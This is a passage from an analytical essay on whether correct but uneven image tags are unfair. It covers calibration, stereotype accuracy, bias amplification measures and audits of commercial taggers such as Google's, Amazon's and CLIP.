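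To show this, he looks for an algorithm that is obviously fair and checks which criteria it violates. Each person in a population is randomly given a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, then randomly assigned to room A or room B. The algorithm has to predict whose coin will land heads. It uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5, without considering which room the person is in. The label is exactly the right evidence, and no other method could be expected to do as well.

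Now suppose the coins happen to fall out as follows, and that they land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

| | Room A (20 people) | Room B (20 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Coins that land heads | 9 + 1 = 10 | 6 + 4 = 10 |
| Predictions of heads | 12/20 = 60% | 10/20 = 50% |
| False positive rate | 3/10 = 30% | 4/10 = 40% |
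| False negative rate | 1/10 = 10% | 4/10 = 40% |
| Heads predictions that are right | 9/12 = 75% | 6/10 = 60% |

Half the coins in each room land heads, so a difference in outcomes can't explain why the algorithm violates ten of the eleven criteria Hedden lists from the literature, including demographic parity and equalised odds. It violates them because room A has mostly clear cases and room B has close calls. The algorithm therefore makes more mistakes in room B, but nobody there has suffered an injustice.

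The one criterion that is met is *calibration within groups*, which requires that, among people in each group with a given score, the share whose coins land heads equals that score. For example, 9 of the 12 people with a score of 0.75 get heads, as does 1 of the 8 with a score of 0.125. Hedden concludes that calibration may be necessary for fairness and that the other ten criteria are not, although violating them can be evidence that something is wrong.

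In Hedden's example, a tagger's confidence score can take the place of the coin's label. If the score for "hard hat" is calibrated, then among pictures that score 0.9, nine in ten pictures of men and nine in ten pictures of women show a hard hat. If the men's hard hats are mostly large and in the foreground, and the women's are mostly small and far away, a calibrated tagger would be less sure about the women's and would miss more of them. On Hedden's reasoning, this need not treat any woman unfairly *because she is a woman*, which is the kind of unfairness his argument is about.

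*People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023), a published reply to Hedden, summarises a paper Hertweck wrote with Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi, which holds that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints. Hedden had already granted that his rooms are unlike races or genders, since nobody has oppressed people for being in room A and being there doesn't affect how a coin lands. He answers that a single fair algorithm that violates a criterion is enough to show that fairness doesn't always require that criterion.

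That answer is correct, but it doesn't refute the reply, because a condition that is unnecessary for coins could still be necessary for some predictions about people. Tagging looks more like those predictions. Hard hats don't come labeled with the probability that they are hard hats, so the tagger has to rely on patterns it learned from pictures of other people, which may have shown far more men than women in hard hats.

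The book chapter *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* instead disputes calibration, the criterion that survives Hedden's argument. It argues that we don't consider a hiring process unfairly biased just because its judgments are uncalibrated, and that there is no obvious reason to treat algorithms differently. If so, calibration isn't necessary for fairness either. This doesn't help the accuracy view, though, because the chapter leaves room for adjusting an algorithm's results afterwards to counteract unequal false positive rates.

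Calibration isn't sufficient for fairness either. In the invented portraits, hair is visible on 98 of 100 women and 90 of 100 men. Suppose the tagger gives "hairstyle" a score of 1 for 54 of the women and 4 of the men, all of whom have visible hair. Of the remaining 46 women, 44 have visible hair, so each of the 46 gets a score of 44/46, or about 0.957. Of the remaining 96 men, 86 do, so each of the 96 gets 86/96, or about 0.896. With a cutoff of 0.96 for everybody, the tagger attaches "hairstyle" to 54 women and 4 men, even though the scores are calibrated within each group and every attached tag is correct.

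Hedden has a possible answer, because he suspects that fairness may also require an algorithm to ignore group membership and anything that stands in for it. This tagger seems to use gender, since it can give a bald man and a man with visible hair the same score but give a woman a higher one. But that answer depends on how the tagger works internally, which someone checking only whether its tags are true would not examine. Hedden also says that calibration is "likely not sufficient". The statistician Sharad Goel argues that it is often best to treat similarly risky people similarly, using the most accurate estimates available. Yet he concedes in the abstract of his talk, in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, that calibration "provides little guarantee that decisions are equitable".

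### When the difference lies in the world

A simpler thought underlies these technical arguments. More men than women in the archive wear hard hats, and the tagger did not create that difference. The association between men and hard hats is *veridical*, meaning that it matches the facts. On this view, anyone who dislikes the association should blame the construction industry, or perhaps whoever collected the pictures.

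Research on gender stereotypes gives this view some support. The University of Bern's *Gender stereotypes reflect what women and men do in their society* describes a 2026 study across many nations by Christa Nater and colleagues, which found that the distribution of women and men into social roles is crucial to these stereotypes. Nater concludes that campaigns to end the stereotypes will probably succeed only once women and men hold equal positions in society. If so, changing image tags without changing who holds which jobs would do little to reduce the stereotypes.

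But the same release also describes how people can find a woman who is a superb rocket engineer "not only surprising but objectionable", and judge her more harshly for it. An accurate belief about what most women do can turn into a standard for what women ought to do. People would then judge the five women in hard hats more harshly, even though the belief was true and the tagger described them correctly.

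It also matters whether the tags match only the images in the archive or the world as well. Women wear 5 of the 35 hard hats in the archive, or 14%. If they made up a quarter of the people in hard hats on real building sites, every tag could be correct and the archive would still underrepresent them. In that case, the collector seems to be at fault rather than the tagger, and the claim that the difference "lies in the world" would be false, because it lies partly in the collection.

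### How accurate stereotypes are

Even if readers learn something about groups from tags, what they learn may be true. Katzman and colleagues define stereotypes as over-generalised beliefs that reproduce social hierarchies. The psychologist Lee Jussim has argued for much of his career against the assumption that stereotypes are inaccurate. *Unasked Questions About Stereotype Accuracy* (Jussim, Stevens and Honeycutt, 2018) defines a stereotype as any belief about a group and its members, true or false, and treats its accuracy as something to measure.

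Jussim's *Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects*, a post for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, explains the method with a class of 30 students who guess the college graduation rates of five groups. The researcher averages the class's guesses for each group and correlates the averages with census figures. This correlation measures the accuracy of the *consensual* stereotype. The same calculation with one student's guesses measures the accuracy of that student's *personal* stereotype. A correlation of 1 means the guesses and facts rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

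Jussim and colleagues report average correlations of about .70 or higher for consensual stereotypes about race, ethnicity and sex in the United States and Canada, and above .40 for personal ones. These correlations are large for social psychology, where fewer than 5% of effects exceed .50. People were no more likely to exaggerate real differences than to understate them. One exception is beliefs about national character, which are almost completely inaccurate when researchers check them against personality questionnaires, but more accurate when they check them against behaviour. Another is beliefs about political parties. Americans usually know which way Democrats and Republicans differ, but often exaggerate the gap by half a standard deviation or more.

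People's guesses can correlate highly with the true figures and still be wrong. Suppose women hold 40%, 50% and 60% of the posts in three occupations, and people guess 20%, 50% and 80%. The guesses correlate perfectly with the true figures, but they turn a 20-point difference between the first and last occupations into a 60-point one. The figures on exaggeration therefore matter as much as the correlations.

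*Gender stereotypes are often accurate but vary in magnitude* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes a later review of 57 studies by Alice Eagly and Judith Hall. People correctly said which sex scored higher on a trait 85% of the time, and the average correlations were .77 for groups of people and .54 for individuals. They were worse at judging the size of the differences, overestimating those in personality and social attitudes and underestimating those in occupations. The last result complicates the case against uneven tags. If people think that men and women do more similar jobs than they really do, a tagger that attached every true profession tag could bring their beliefs closer to the facts.

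None of these studies looked at tags, so applying them to tags is part of the reconstruction. They do raise doubts about one step in Katzman and colleagues' argument. Jussim points out that if only inaccurate beliefs count as stereotypes, researchers have to show that a belief is inaccurate before they call it one. By the same reasoning, anyone who says that correct tags teach an over-generalised belief should show that the belief over-generalises. The average accuracy of many other beliefs can't show whether this one does.

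The accuracy research mostly doesn't apply to the pattern of professions and appearance, though. People allegedly learn from this pattern that looks matter most about women and work matters most about men, which isn't an estimate of anything. Jussim and colleagues say that researchers can check only descriptive beliefs, and they set aside beliefs like "girls should wear pink" because there is no fact to compare them with. A belief about what matters seems to belong with these.

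Jussim offers another argument for the accuracy view. He reports that when people have clear and relevant information about an individual, it has a massive effect on their judgment, and stereotypes have little or no effect. A correct tag is information about an individual, so the tag "hard hat" on a woman's picture could weaken a reader's assumptions about her, if the tagger attaches it.

### Percentages and generic beliefs

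The psychologists Bian and Cimpian doubt that these correlations show that people judge groups accurately. They were responding to Jussim's *Précis of Social Perception and Social Reality* (2017), which summarizes his book and concludes that people's perceptions of groups are at least moderately accurate. Bian and Cimpian distinguish *statistical* beliefs, about how many members of a group have some feature, from *generic* beliefs, about the group as a whole. "Fewer than 1% of mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" expresses a statistical belief, and "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" expresses a generic one. If stereotypes are generic beliefs, such as "women are ...", then people's guesses about percentages are largely irrelevant to whether the stereotypes are accurate. If stereotypes are statistical beliefs, they may well be accurate, but Bian and Cimpian think that people more readily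 use generic beliefs to reason about a group and its members.

Whether people accept a generic claim depends only loosely on how many members of the group it is true of. They accept the one about mosquitoes although it is true of very few, and they reject "books are paperbacks" although most books are. Once they have accepted a generic belief, counterexamples do little to change it. In one experiment, four-year-olds heard that "pagons", an invented kind of creature, were friendly. Children who then saw an unfriendly pagon still expected new pagons to be friendly as often as children who hadn't seen one.

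People also infer more from generic claims than the evidence supports. When participants heard unfamiliar generic claims, most assumed that over 90% of the category had the feature. People also tend to attribute such features to the group's inner nature. So someone could know the correct percentage and still rely on the generic belief when meeting a member of the group. Bian and Cimpian cite a study of people's expectations about unfamiliar members of a category. Participants' agreement with generic claims predicted these expectations better than their own percentage estimates did, with an effect 53% larger.

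Jussim objects in his post that Bian and Cimpian present no data on what share of people's beliefs about groups are generic. He accuses them of treating a process that could cause errors as proof of errors. He also thinks they read too much into generic sentences, since he would say "Alaska is cold" while knowing that Juneau often reaches 70 degrees Fahrenheit. Finally, he argues that if people had no grasp of the statistics, their guesses could not match the facts as closely as they do.

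Jussim is right that his critics haven't shown how common generic beliefs are. But his last point misses their argument, since they accept that people may know the statistics and say that this knowledge has less influence than generic beliefs. *Investigating the cognitive structure of stereotypes* (Hammond and Cimpian, 2017) later found that generic beliefs about social groups predict social judgments better than statistical beliefs do. Jussim had asked for evidence about people instead of mosquitoes, and this study provides some, although it doesn't show what share of stereotypes are generic.

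Someone who reads the hard-hat tags could come to believe that about 30% of these men and 5% of these women wear hard hats, which is accurate, or simply that "men wear hard hats." The second belief is harder to assess, because 70 of the 100 men have none, and someone who hears it may assume that nearly all men do and that this is part of what men are like. However, the experiments used sentences about groups, while a tag describes one person's picture. Readers may form generic beliefs from tags too, but these studies don't establish that they do.

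### Fair and still harmful

Even if all the arguments against demographic parity succeed, it doesn't follow that accuracy is enough for fairness. A fair court need not convict men and women at equal rates, but a court that convicted only guilty people could still be unfair if prosecutors ignored the crimes of one sex. Hardt et al. and Hedden argue that a system can be fair without satisfying certain statistical conditions, but neither claims that true outputs make it fair.

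Fairness also would not rule out harm. Even though Hedden rejects ten criteria of fairness, he says that using a fair algorithm might worsen harmful stereotypes "simply by making salient certain statistical information about those groups". This is very close to the complaint about correct tags. He leaves open whether such effects count as unfairness to a group, rather than unfairness to individuals because of their group.

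Hedden advises dealing with the side effects elsewhere if possible. He compares the problem to a congestion charge, which costs poorer drivers a larger share of their income. A city could exempt them, but it might do better to charge everyone and cut taxes for low earners. The equivalent for tags might be a note explaining why so few of the women have hard hats. Hedden doubts that such disclaimers work fully, and he notes that algorithm designers often have no power over the wider society. He thinks there is good reason, in at least some cases, to change or abandon an algorithm that is itself fair.

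Much of the dispute therefore disappears, because Katzman and colleagues claim that uneven tags can harm a group, while on the accuracy view, correct tags are not unfair. These claims could both be right about the flawless hard-hat tagger. But anyone who thinks that a true belief can itself wrong the person it is about may still find the tagger unfair.

The disagreement about "hairstyle" is real, because the tagger applies the word to women's visible hair far more often than to men's, which violates equalised odds. People who agree on what "fair" means could also still disagree about what to do about hard hats. Making the tag rates equal would take at least 25 mistakes in 200 pictures, and someone who accepts that the original tags were fair could still think the harm to women serious enough to justify those mistakes.

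## Views that object only to some differences

Someone who objects to the "hairstyle" tags but not the "hard hat" tags needs a rule that distinguishes them. Research on image and language systems suggests three such rules. One could object only when pictures with the same content get different tags, only when a difference supports a social hierarchy, or only when a system exaggerates the differences in its training data. Researchers mostly meant these ideas as ways of finding or explaining problems, and did not claim that every other difference is acceptable. Treating any one of them as the only ground for objection turns it into a moral position, and these positions can conflict.

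### Same content, different tags

Schwemmer and colleagues used conditional demographic parity to measure bias. As a moral standard, it means that a tagger should not describe the same thing differently depending on whose picture it appears in, because like cases deserve like treatment. If a congresswoman's hair is worth mentioning, so is a congressman's. Wang and colleagues imagine a captioning system that treats a soccer ball as salient only beside a masculine-looking person, or mentions a paintbrush only if the person holding it has light skin. The developers could not blame these differences on the world, because the ball or the brush is in every picture.

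Official portraits of members of Congress suit this standard well, since everyone in them has the same job, wears business clothes and looks at the camera. Even so, Schwemmer and colleagues estimated that Google's service gave women's portraits 5.3 labels about physical traits, compared with 1.8 for men's, and 3 labels about occupation, compared with 4.7. Part of the gap in physical labels is unobjectionable, because no congressman had long hair to label, but the gap in occupation labels is harder to justify.

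The standard works only if people agree on what a picture shows. Google's service attached "smile" to more than 90% of the congresswomen and fewer than 25% of the congressmen, while the researchers judged that 91% of the women and 86% of the men were smiling. Many of the faces were borderline, so this is a less clear violation than it appears, and the researchers advise against using such an ambiguous label at all. The standard also depends on the reference used. If one compares a system's captions with captions that people wrote, people's habits in choosing what to mention become part of the "content", and a system that copies those habits will pass.

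The main difficulty is that the pictures may be skewed. In *Men Also Do Laundry*, Zhao, Andrews and Xiang (2022) examined imSitu, a collection of pictures labelled with activities. In its pictures of people unloading things, the men tend to be outdoors with packages, while the women are indoors with laundry or dishes. Even the men indoors are unloading boxes or equipment. A tagger could mention packages and dishes at the same rate when they appear and still present women as the people who do the housework.

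The same problem exists on a much larger scale. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) used software to describe about 200 million people in a huge collection of web pictures. Weapons and the military were among the topics most strongly associated with men who looked Middle Eastern, and flowers and pregnancy were among those for women who looked White. (These categories are rough, since two people who labelled a sample by race and ethnicity agreed only moderately.) If a tagger mentioned the rifles and flowers in these pictures at the same rate for every group, it would satisfy conditional parity and still pass these associations on to its users.

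A defender may be right to blame the photographers and collectors, but that doesn't help anyone whose group looks worse as a result. Conditional parity also forbids too much. A tagger that mentioned grass more often behind men than behind women would violate it, as the "hairstyle" tagger does, but it is hard to see why anyone should mind.

### Differences that support a hierarchy

In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) reviewed 146 papers on "bias" in language software and found that 32% had no apparent moral motivation. They ask researchers to explain which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why, and to base the answer on how language helps to keep some groups below others. This hierarchy standard explains why people don't object when the tag "grass" is distributed unevenly, since that difference doesn't help to keep any group below another.

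Blodgett and colleagues' main example is African-American English. Software for detecting toxic language rates tweets with features of this dialect as more offensive than other tweets. They think that describing this as a difference in performance between two kinds of text leaves out the main problem. Schools, courts and people offering housing already penalise speakers of the dialect, and the ratings repeat an old belief that it is bad English. By this reasoning, an equal gap between two dialects without such a history would matter less.

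The hierarchy standard covers skewed pictures as well as skewed mentions, because a correct "rifle" tag can support a hierarchy at any mention rate. The direction of a difference also matters. Wang and Russakovsky (2021) note in *Directional Bias Amplification* that tagging too many women as cooking has a worse connotation than tagging too many men. In the web pictures that Girrbach and colleagues studied, men appeared with crime-related words 57% more often than their share of the pictures would predict, and people who looked Middle Eastern 206% more often. On the hierarchy standard, the second figure is alarming and the first matters much less, since men do not rank below women. Some people will find it one-sided to judge the two figures so differently.

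Somebody has to decide which differences support a hierarchy. Blodgett and colleagues want researchers to start from the experience of the communities that a system affects, and there is some evidence that researchers' guesses are unreliable. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, asked 80 people in the United States whether everyday objects were stereotypically associated with men, women or neither. Only 13 of the 80 objects were considered stereotypes by more than half of the people asked about them, and 18 were considered stereotypes by nobody. Keyboards were among the 18, although Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, had listed "keyboard" among their examples of problematic gender bias. Of the 14 people asked about ties, 11 associated them with men, but participants considered this link less harmful than the one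 between men and baseball gloves. These numbers are small, and a stereotype need not support a hierarchy, but the mismatch over keyboards is still a reason to doubt researchers' guesses.

Asking people doesn't settle the matter, though. In a later experiment by Wang, Bai and colleagues, men tended to find it more harmful when software wrongly detected items such as cosmetics on men than on women. The researchers suspect that some men felt their masculinity was threatened. A developer who relied on these reports would prioritize keeping "cosmetics" off pictures of men, which would protect norms that an opponent of gender hierarchy wants to weaken. Someone still has to judge which complaints reflect a hierarchy, and people disagree about that for political reasons, which a survey can't resolve.

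Flattering differences are also difficult to judge, because praise can help keep a group in a lower position. Among web captions with some emotional tone, Girrbach and colleagues found that 21% were negative for pictures of women and 33% for pictures of men, which seems to favour women. Wang, Bai and colleagues, however, describe how people who think of women as warm but less competent may feel protective towards them and then not promote them. A tagger that called mostly women "beautiful" could flatter them and still reinforce the idea that their looks are what matters. If it used the word less often for Black people than for white people, the harm would come from withholding the compliment.

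Both readings are plausible, but if both praise and a lack of praise can count as signs of subordination, a critic can interpret almost any difference as part of a hierarchy. People who hold this view should be able to say beforehand which pattern of "beautiful" tags they would accept.

### Exaggerating the training data

The third position holds developers responsible only for the differences their system adds, so it doesn't have to say which differences are bad. It objects to *bias amplification*, which happens when a trained system's output shows a larger difference between groups than its training data did. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) explains that this notion of bias doesn't depend on any prior idea of parity.

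The best-known example comes from Zhao, Wang and colleagues, who trained a system on imSitu in 2017. For each activity they computed a bias score, which for women and cooking is

*b*(cooking, woman) = *c*(cooking, woman) / [*c*(cooking, woman) + *c*(cooking, man)],

where *c* counts the pictures with that combination of labels. Men were the cooks in 33% of the training pictures labelled "cooking", but in only 16% of the pictures that the trained system labelled that way. Women's score therefore rose from about 0.67 to 0.84. Across 212 activities, the scores that already leaned towards one gender rose by an average of 0.050. Across 66 kinds of object in COCO, a widely used set of everyday photographs, they rose by 0.036.

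Zhao, Wang and colleagues then adjusted the system's predictions to bring each ratio within 0.05 of its training value. This cut the average amplification by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy. Men's share of the cooks rose to 20%. Even a perfect correction would have raised it only to 33%, because the method's target is the training ratio. These systems are nearly a decade old, so the figures don't show what current ones do.

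The 2017 system had to name the cook as a man or a woman, so it could exaggerate the skew by calling male cooks women. Correct tags can also exaggerate a skew if the tagger omits them more often for one group. Suppose 33 men and 67 women are cooking in 100 pictures, and a tagger attaches "cooking" to 11 of the men and 58 of the women. Every tag is correct, but men are 16% of the tagged cooks and 33% of all the cooks.

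Wang and Russakovsky separated these two routes. In one, a person's group affects which tag the system attaches, and in the other, the object or activity affects which group the system assigns. Only the first matters for correct tags that don't name a group. To measure it, they take each group and tag and compute

Δ = Pr(system attaches tag | group) − Pr(training label includes tag | group).

Δ keeps its sign if the training data link the tag positively with the group, and otherwise its sign is reversed. The final score is the average of these values over all groups and tags, and a positive score means amplification.

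Suppose the training pictures resembled the invented "hairstyle" portraits and had labels that recorded all visible hair. Then Δ is 0.54 − 0.98 = −0.44 for women and 0.04 − 0.90 = −0.86 for men. Hair is slightly more common among the women, so the men's figure changes sign, and the score is (−0.44 + 0.86)/2 = 0.21. The tagger omits the word for both groups, but does so much more often for men that the gap grows. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), on the automated scoring of English learners, likewise breaks amplification down into false positives and false negatives.

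The directional measure also changed the interpretation of the older results. In the 2017 predictions, men's share of the pictures with keyboards had risen from 70% to 83%. But Wang and Russakovsky found that the system reported keyboards too rarely in pictures of men. Men's share rose because the system labeled too many people with keyboards as men. Adjusting the system's threshold for "man" cut the average amplification for objects from 0.040 to 0.001. When they trained a different model on the same photographs, the effect of gender on object tags was indistinguishable from zero (0.0009, with a margin of error of 0.0017). The evidence that these systems exaggerated the tags themselves is therefore much weaker than the cooking example suggests.

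Large effects in opposite directions can average out to near zero, so Zhao, Andrews and Xiang add up the sizes of the changes and ignore their signs. They also measure combinations of labels, because a data set can be balanced for each label separately but skewed for two together. Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, point to skews in unlabelled features. Half the cooks in a data set might be women, but if mostly the women wear hairnets, a system could learn to link hairnets, cooking and women. Their measure tests how well a second program can guess, from a person's gender, first the true labels and then the system's output.

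In controlled tests, *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) found amplification mainly when a person's group was easier to recognise than the thing the system had to label. This is worrying for tags like "executive", since gender is usually easier to see than rank. *A Task-Level Bias Taxonomy for Historical Image Retrieval* (2026) reports that newer captioning models amplify the differences by skin colour in their training captions.

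Girrbach and colleagues tested how well the web pictures predicted gender bias in two kinds of model trained on such data, those that match pictures with text and those that generate pictures. A straight-line fit accounted for 60–70% of the variation in bias between words. This doesn't show how much bias the models added, because a straight line can fit well even if a model doubles every gap in the data.

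Objecting only to amplification excuses whatever skew the data already had. Wang and Russakovsky acknowledge that a perfectly accurate system has zero amplification and that their measure doesn't require anyone to correct existing biases. If the people who labelled the training pictures mentioned hair for 54% of the women and 4% of the men, the "hairstyle" tagger would get a perfect score for copying them. Two taggers with identical output could also get different scores, with the better score going to the one trained on more skewed data.

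The choice of baseline can reverse the result. Wang and Russakovsky had a language model fill in missing pronouns in sentences about occupations. Its output scored 0.137, which is amplification, when compared with an even split between "he" and "she", but −0.125 when compared with American employment figures. Outsiders usually don't know what data commercial taggers were trained on. For models that learn from examples in a prompt, those examples are another possible baseline, since *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (2026) found that examples showing one gender shift a model's captions towards that gender.

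### Five views on four tags

The table shows which differences are objectionable under each view. "Hairstyle" and "necktie" refer to the invented portraits, "hard hat" to the flawless tagger, and "beautiful" to a tagger that applies the word less often to Black people than to white people. The entries for amplification are for a case where the training pictures resembled the tagged ones and their labels recorded every necktie and hard hat.

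| View | "Hairstyle" | "Necktie" | "Hard hat" | "Beautiful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy view | Depends | No | No | Depends |
| Conditional parity | Yes | No | No | Depends |
| Hierarchy standard | Yes | Probably | Unclear | Yes |
| Amplification only | Depends | No | No | Depends |
| Strict demographic parity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

On the accuracy view, the verdict on the "hairstyle" tags depends on whether "the same standard" applies to deciding which correct tags to include. On the amplification view, the tags are objectionable if the training labels recorded all visible hair, and acceptable if the labels were as uneven as the tagger's output.

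The "necktie" tagger reduces the difference in its training data. It misses half of the men's neckties, so a gap of 90 percentage points shrinks to 45. The hierarchy standard probably still counts against it, because neckties suggest authority and only men get the tag. The survey participants, however, were not very worried about ties. It is less clear whether the standard counts against tagging hard hats. They suggest manual work, which often has lower status than office work, but the tags could also reinforce the idea that women don't belong in the building trades.

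The five views come closest to agreeing about "hairstyle", which none of them fully accepts. They also nearly agree that "hard hat" is acceptable, since three accept it and only strict demographic parity definitely objects to it. They divide in much the same way over "necktie", except that the hierarchy standard leans towards objecting.

These views disagree about the tag "beautiful" mainly because the gap could come from the tagger or from the people who judge beauty. Under conditional parity, the gap is objectionable only if it comes from the tagger. If the judges themselves favour white faces, the tagger may satisfy conditional parity without amplifying any difference. Someone who holds the accuracy view would then have to ask whether the judges applied the same standard to everyone.

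## Whether leaving out true tags counts as an error

People who hold the accuracy view can defend the invented "hairstyle" tagger only if accuracy depends solely on the tags it attaches. If leaving out a true tag also counts as an error, the tagger made that error for 44 women and 86 men, and people who hold this view should object to it too. The dispute over correct tags would then be only about differences in prevalence, such as those behind the "necktie" and "hard hat" tags. How much this would narrow the dispute depends on how often real systems describe the same thing differently for different groups, which several teams have tried to measure.

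### When a missing tag is a mistake

Omissions can't all be errors. If 200 words are true of Microsoft's blue house and the tagger returned 23, counting every omission as an error would give it 177 errors on a picture that nobody would complain about. Schwemmer and colleagues think high precision with low recall is probably unavoidable in image labelling.

They nevertheless write of "errors of omission" when they discuss a related tool, a detector in Google's service at the time that located men and women in pictures. It found 85.8% of the men and 75.5% of the women in the official portraits of members of Congress, each of which shows one person. In photographs that the members had posted on Twitter, it found 45.3% of the men and 25.8% of the women whom human checkers saw. It rarely reported a person who wasn't there. Missing about a quarter of the women in single-person portraits is clearly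 an error, because a person detector is meant to find everybody.

Whether an omission is an error therefore depends on what a tagger is supposed to do, and researchers disagree about that. Wang and colleagues write that tagging, unlike captioning, aims to identify everything in a picture, whereas Katzman and colleagues expect a tagger to pick out what is salient. On the first definition, every failure to tag visible hair is an error, and the invented tagger made about twice as many errors on men as on women. On the second, hair may not be worth mentioning in an official portrait, in which case the omissions would be correct and tagging the hair of 54 women would be the mistake. Under either definition, the tagger served one group worse than the other.

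The index of a history book can leave out most of the book's words and still be good. But suppose it lists nine in ten of the pages that mention generals and one in ten of those that mention nurses. Even if every page number is right, it is a bad index, because a reader who relied on it would think that the book had little to say about nurses. Schwemmer and colleagues warn of the same mistake with tags. A researcher who counted Google's labels for the congressional portraits might conclude that the men's pictures were about business and the women's about fashion, although all were professional portraits of people with the same job.

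Calling the index uneven rather than inaccurate is partly a choice of words, and it doesn't excuse the tagger, because the accuracy view also requires the same standard for everyone. A better defence is that the tagger applied the same standard to different kinds of pictures, as in the earlier case of small and distant hard hats. Auditors can answer this defence only if the thing the tag names is about equally easy to see in both groups' pictures.

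### Portraits of members of Congress

The congressional portraits come close to meeting that condition. Schwemmer and colleagues say that Google's labels can be "correct and biased at the same time", but they use different pictures to show that the labels are correct and that they are biased.

To test correctness, they hired online workers to check 9,250 of the 198,170 pictures that members had tweeted between January 2017 and June 2018. Each picture came with five labels, some that Google's tagger had given it with at least 75% confidence and others that were decoys taken from other pictures. At least three workers judged each picture. The workers mostly accepted Google's labels and rejected the decoys, and more of them agreed with a Google label when the tagger's confidence in it was higher.

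However, the threefold gap in physical labels and the smaller, opposite gap in occupation labels come from the portraits, whose labels the workers did not check. Many of the physical labels are probably correct, since traits such as brown hair are easy to see. The occupation labels are more doubtful. Everyone in the portraits was a legislator, but Google's tagger gave men labels such as "military officer" and "white collar worker". The only occupation it gave women more often than men was "television presenter". Some of the occupation gap may therefore come from false labels on men rather than true labels missing from women. The label "girl" was certainly false, because the youngest member was 34.

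The evidence about hair is firmer because the researchers counted how many portraits showed it. Hats hid the hair in 2% of the women's portraits. Among the men, 3% were completely bald and another 7% had hair only at the sides. Even counting all of those men as having no hair, women were only 1.1 times as likely as men to have visible hair. That difference explains almost none of the gap in tagging, since more than half of the women got the tag "hairstyle" and very few of the men did. "Black hair" and "brown hair" followed a similar pattern. "Short hair" and "bald", which would have suited many of the men, did not appear at all.

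Men's portraits also got more labels about clothing, which complicates the claim that taggers describe women's looks and men's work, since clothes are part of how a person looks. It would be more accurate to say that taggers describe women's bodies and men's clothes and jobs. Neckties, which none of the women wore, may account for part of the clothing gap.

The researchers repeated the test with Amazon's and Microsoft's services and found similar patterns, but with more clear mistakes. Amazon's tagger gave men the tags "attorney" and "executive", and gave women "teen", "kid" and "home decor". Microsoft's gave women "cake" and "kitchen", though the portraits showed neither. These tags suggest that the taggers had learned stereotypes, but they are weak evidence about omission, and they already count as errors under the accuracy view. The hair labels are the best evidence in this audit that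 a tagger can treat groups differently without applying a false tag.

### One grey T-shirt, six taggers

In *Fairness in Proprietary Image Tagging Algorithms*, Kyriakou, Barlas and colleagues (2019) sent six commercial taggers 597 portraits from a database made by psychologists. Everyone in them has a neutral expression and wears the same grey T-shirt, which removes the problem of clothing. The researchers treated a portrait as tagged male if it got more masculine words than feminine ones, and as tagged female if it got more feminine words. They then compared the result with the gender each person had reported.

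| Service | Share of men tagged male | Share of women tagged female | "Male" results that were right | "Female" results that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 50% | 3% | 99% | 100% |
| Imagga | 98% | 0.3% | 61% | 100% |
| Amazon | 23% | 87% | 100% | 81% |

Google's and Imagga's taggers both tagged almost none of the 307 women as female. Google's mostly attached no gendered words to them, while Imagga's tagged nearly everyone it classified by gender as a man. If accuracy concerns only the attached words, Google's tagger made almost no errors and Imagga's made a great many. Yet someone who searched the portraits for women would have found hardly any with either service. The missing tags made the results nearly as useless as the false ones did, which seems to me the strongest practical reason to count unequal omissions as errors.

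Amazon's tagger did the opposite, returning no masculine tag for most of the men, so commercial taggers did not all favour the same group.

The same audit found patterns that don't fit the idea of omission. The tagger from Clarifai, an image-recognition company, used "cute", "pretty", "sexy" and "attractive" only for women, and used words about attractiveness less often for Black people than for others. It tagged 55 portraits with "intelligence", and 53 of them showed men. Nobody can see intelligence in a photograph of a face, so the error is using the tag at all, rather than leaving it off the women. Kyriakou and colleagues acknowledge the wider problem that there is no agreed list of words a tagger should use for a person.

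*Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (Rondina, Vinci and colleagues, 2025), a later test of Clarifai's and Amazon's services, has the same limitation. It used 400 faces, half of them of people with Down syndrome. Clarifai's tagger gave 316 labels about looks to women and 135 to men, and gave most of its labels about education to men. The researchers did not check whether the labels about looks were true. Other results were wrong, such as classifying adults with Down syndrome as children. The work dates from a 2023 conference, so even this test may not describe the current services.

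### Thresholds and word lists

A true tag can be left out because of a setting that somebody chose. *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) showed this with CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a picture matches each phrase on a list the user supplies. The researchers gave CLIP the congressional portraits and all the labels that Google's, Amazon's and Microsoft's services had returned for them, then compared two score cutoffs, 4% and 0.5%.

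With a 4% cutoff, CLIP attached "executive" and "doctor" disproportionately to men, and "brown hair" and "blonde" to women. With a 0.5% cutoff, "executive" and "military person", which it had not used for women at 4%, appeared for both sexes, and the labels that most distinguished the men became words like "suit" and "tie". A small difference in scores can produce this effect. If "executive" scores 5% for a man's portrait and 3% for a woman's, only the man gets the tag at the 4% cutoff, but both get it at 0.5%.

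A developer therefore can't always blame the model for an omission. But lowering the cutoff can replace missing tags with false ones. When Agarwal and colleagues used a list of 300 occupations with a 4% cutoff, the top labels for both women and men included "lawmaker" and "legislator". Lowering the cutoff to 0.5% brought in "nanny" and "housekeeper" for women and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. It also did little about the uneven use of hair tags, because the words that described women were still uncommon for men. These results are only a rough guide to commercial taggers, since OpenAI did not design CLIP to give a picture several labels.

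Omission and error aren't always separate problems, because leaving a word out of the list of possible labels can help cause false ones. In another experiment, CLIP had to choose one label for each face from a list that included crime-related words and animal names. It put 29.5% of people aged 10 to 19 into those offensive categories. When the researchers added the word "child" to the list, the share fell to 14.7%.

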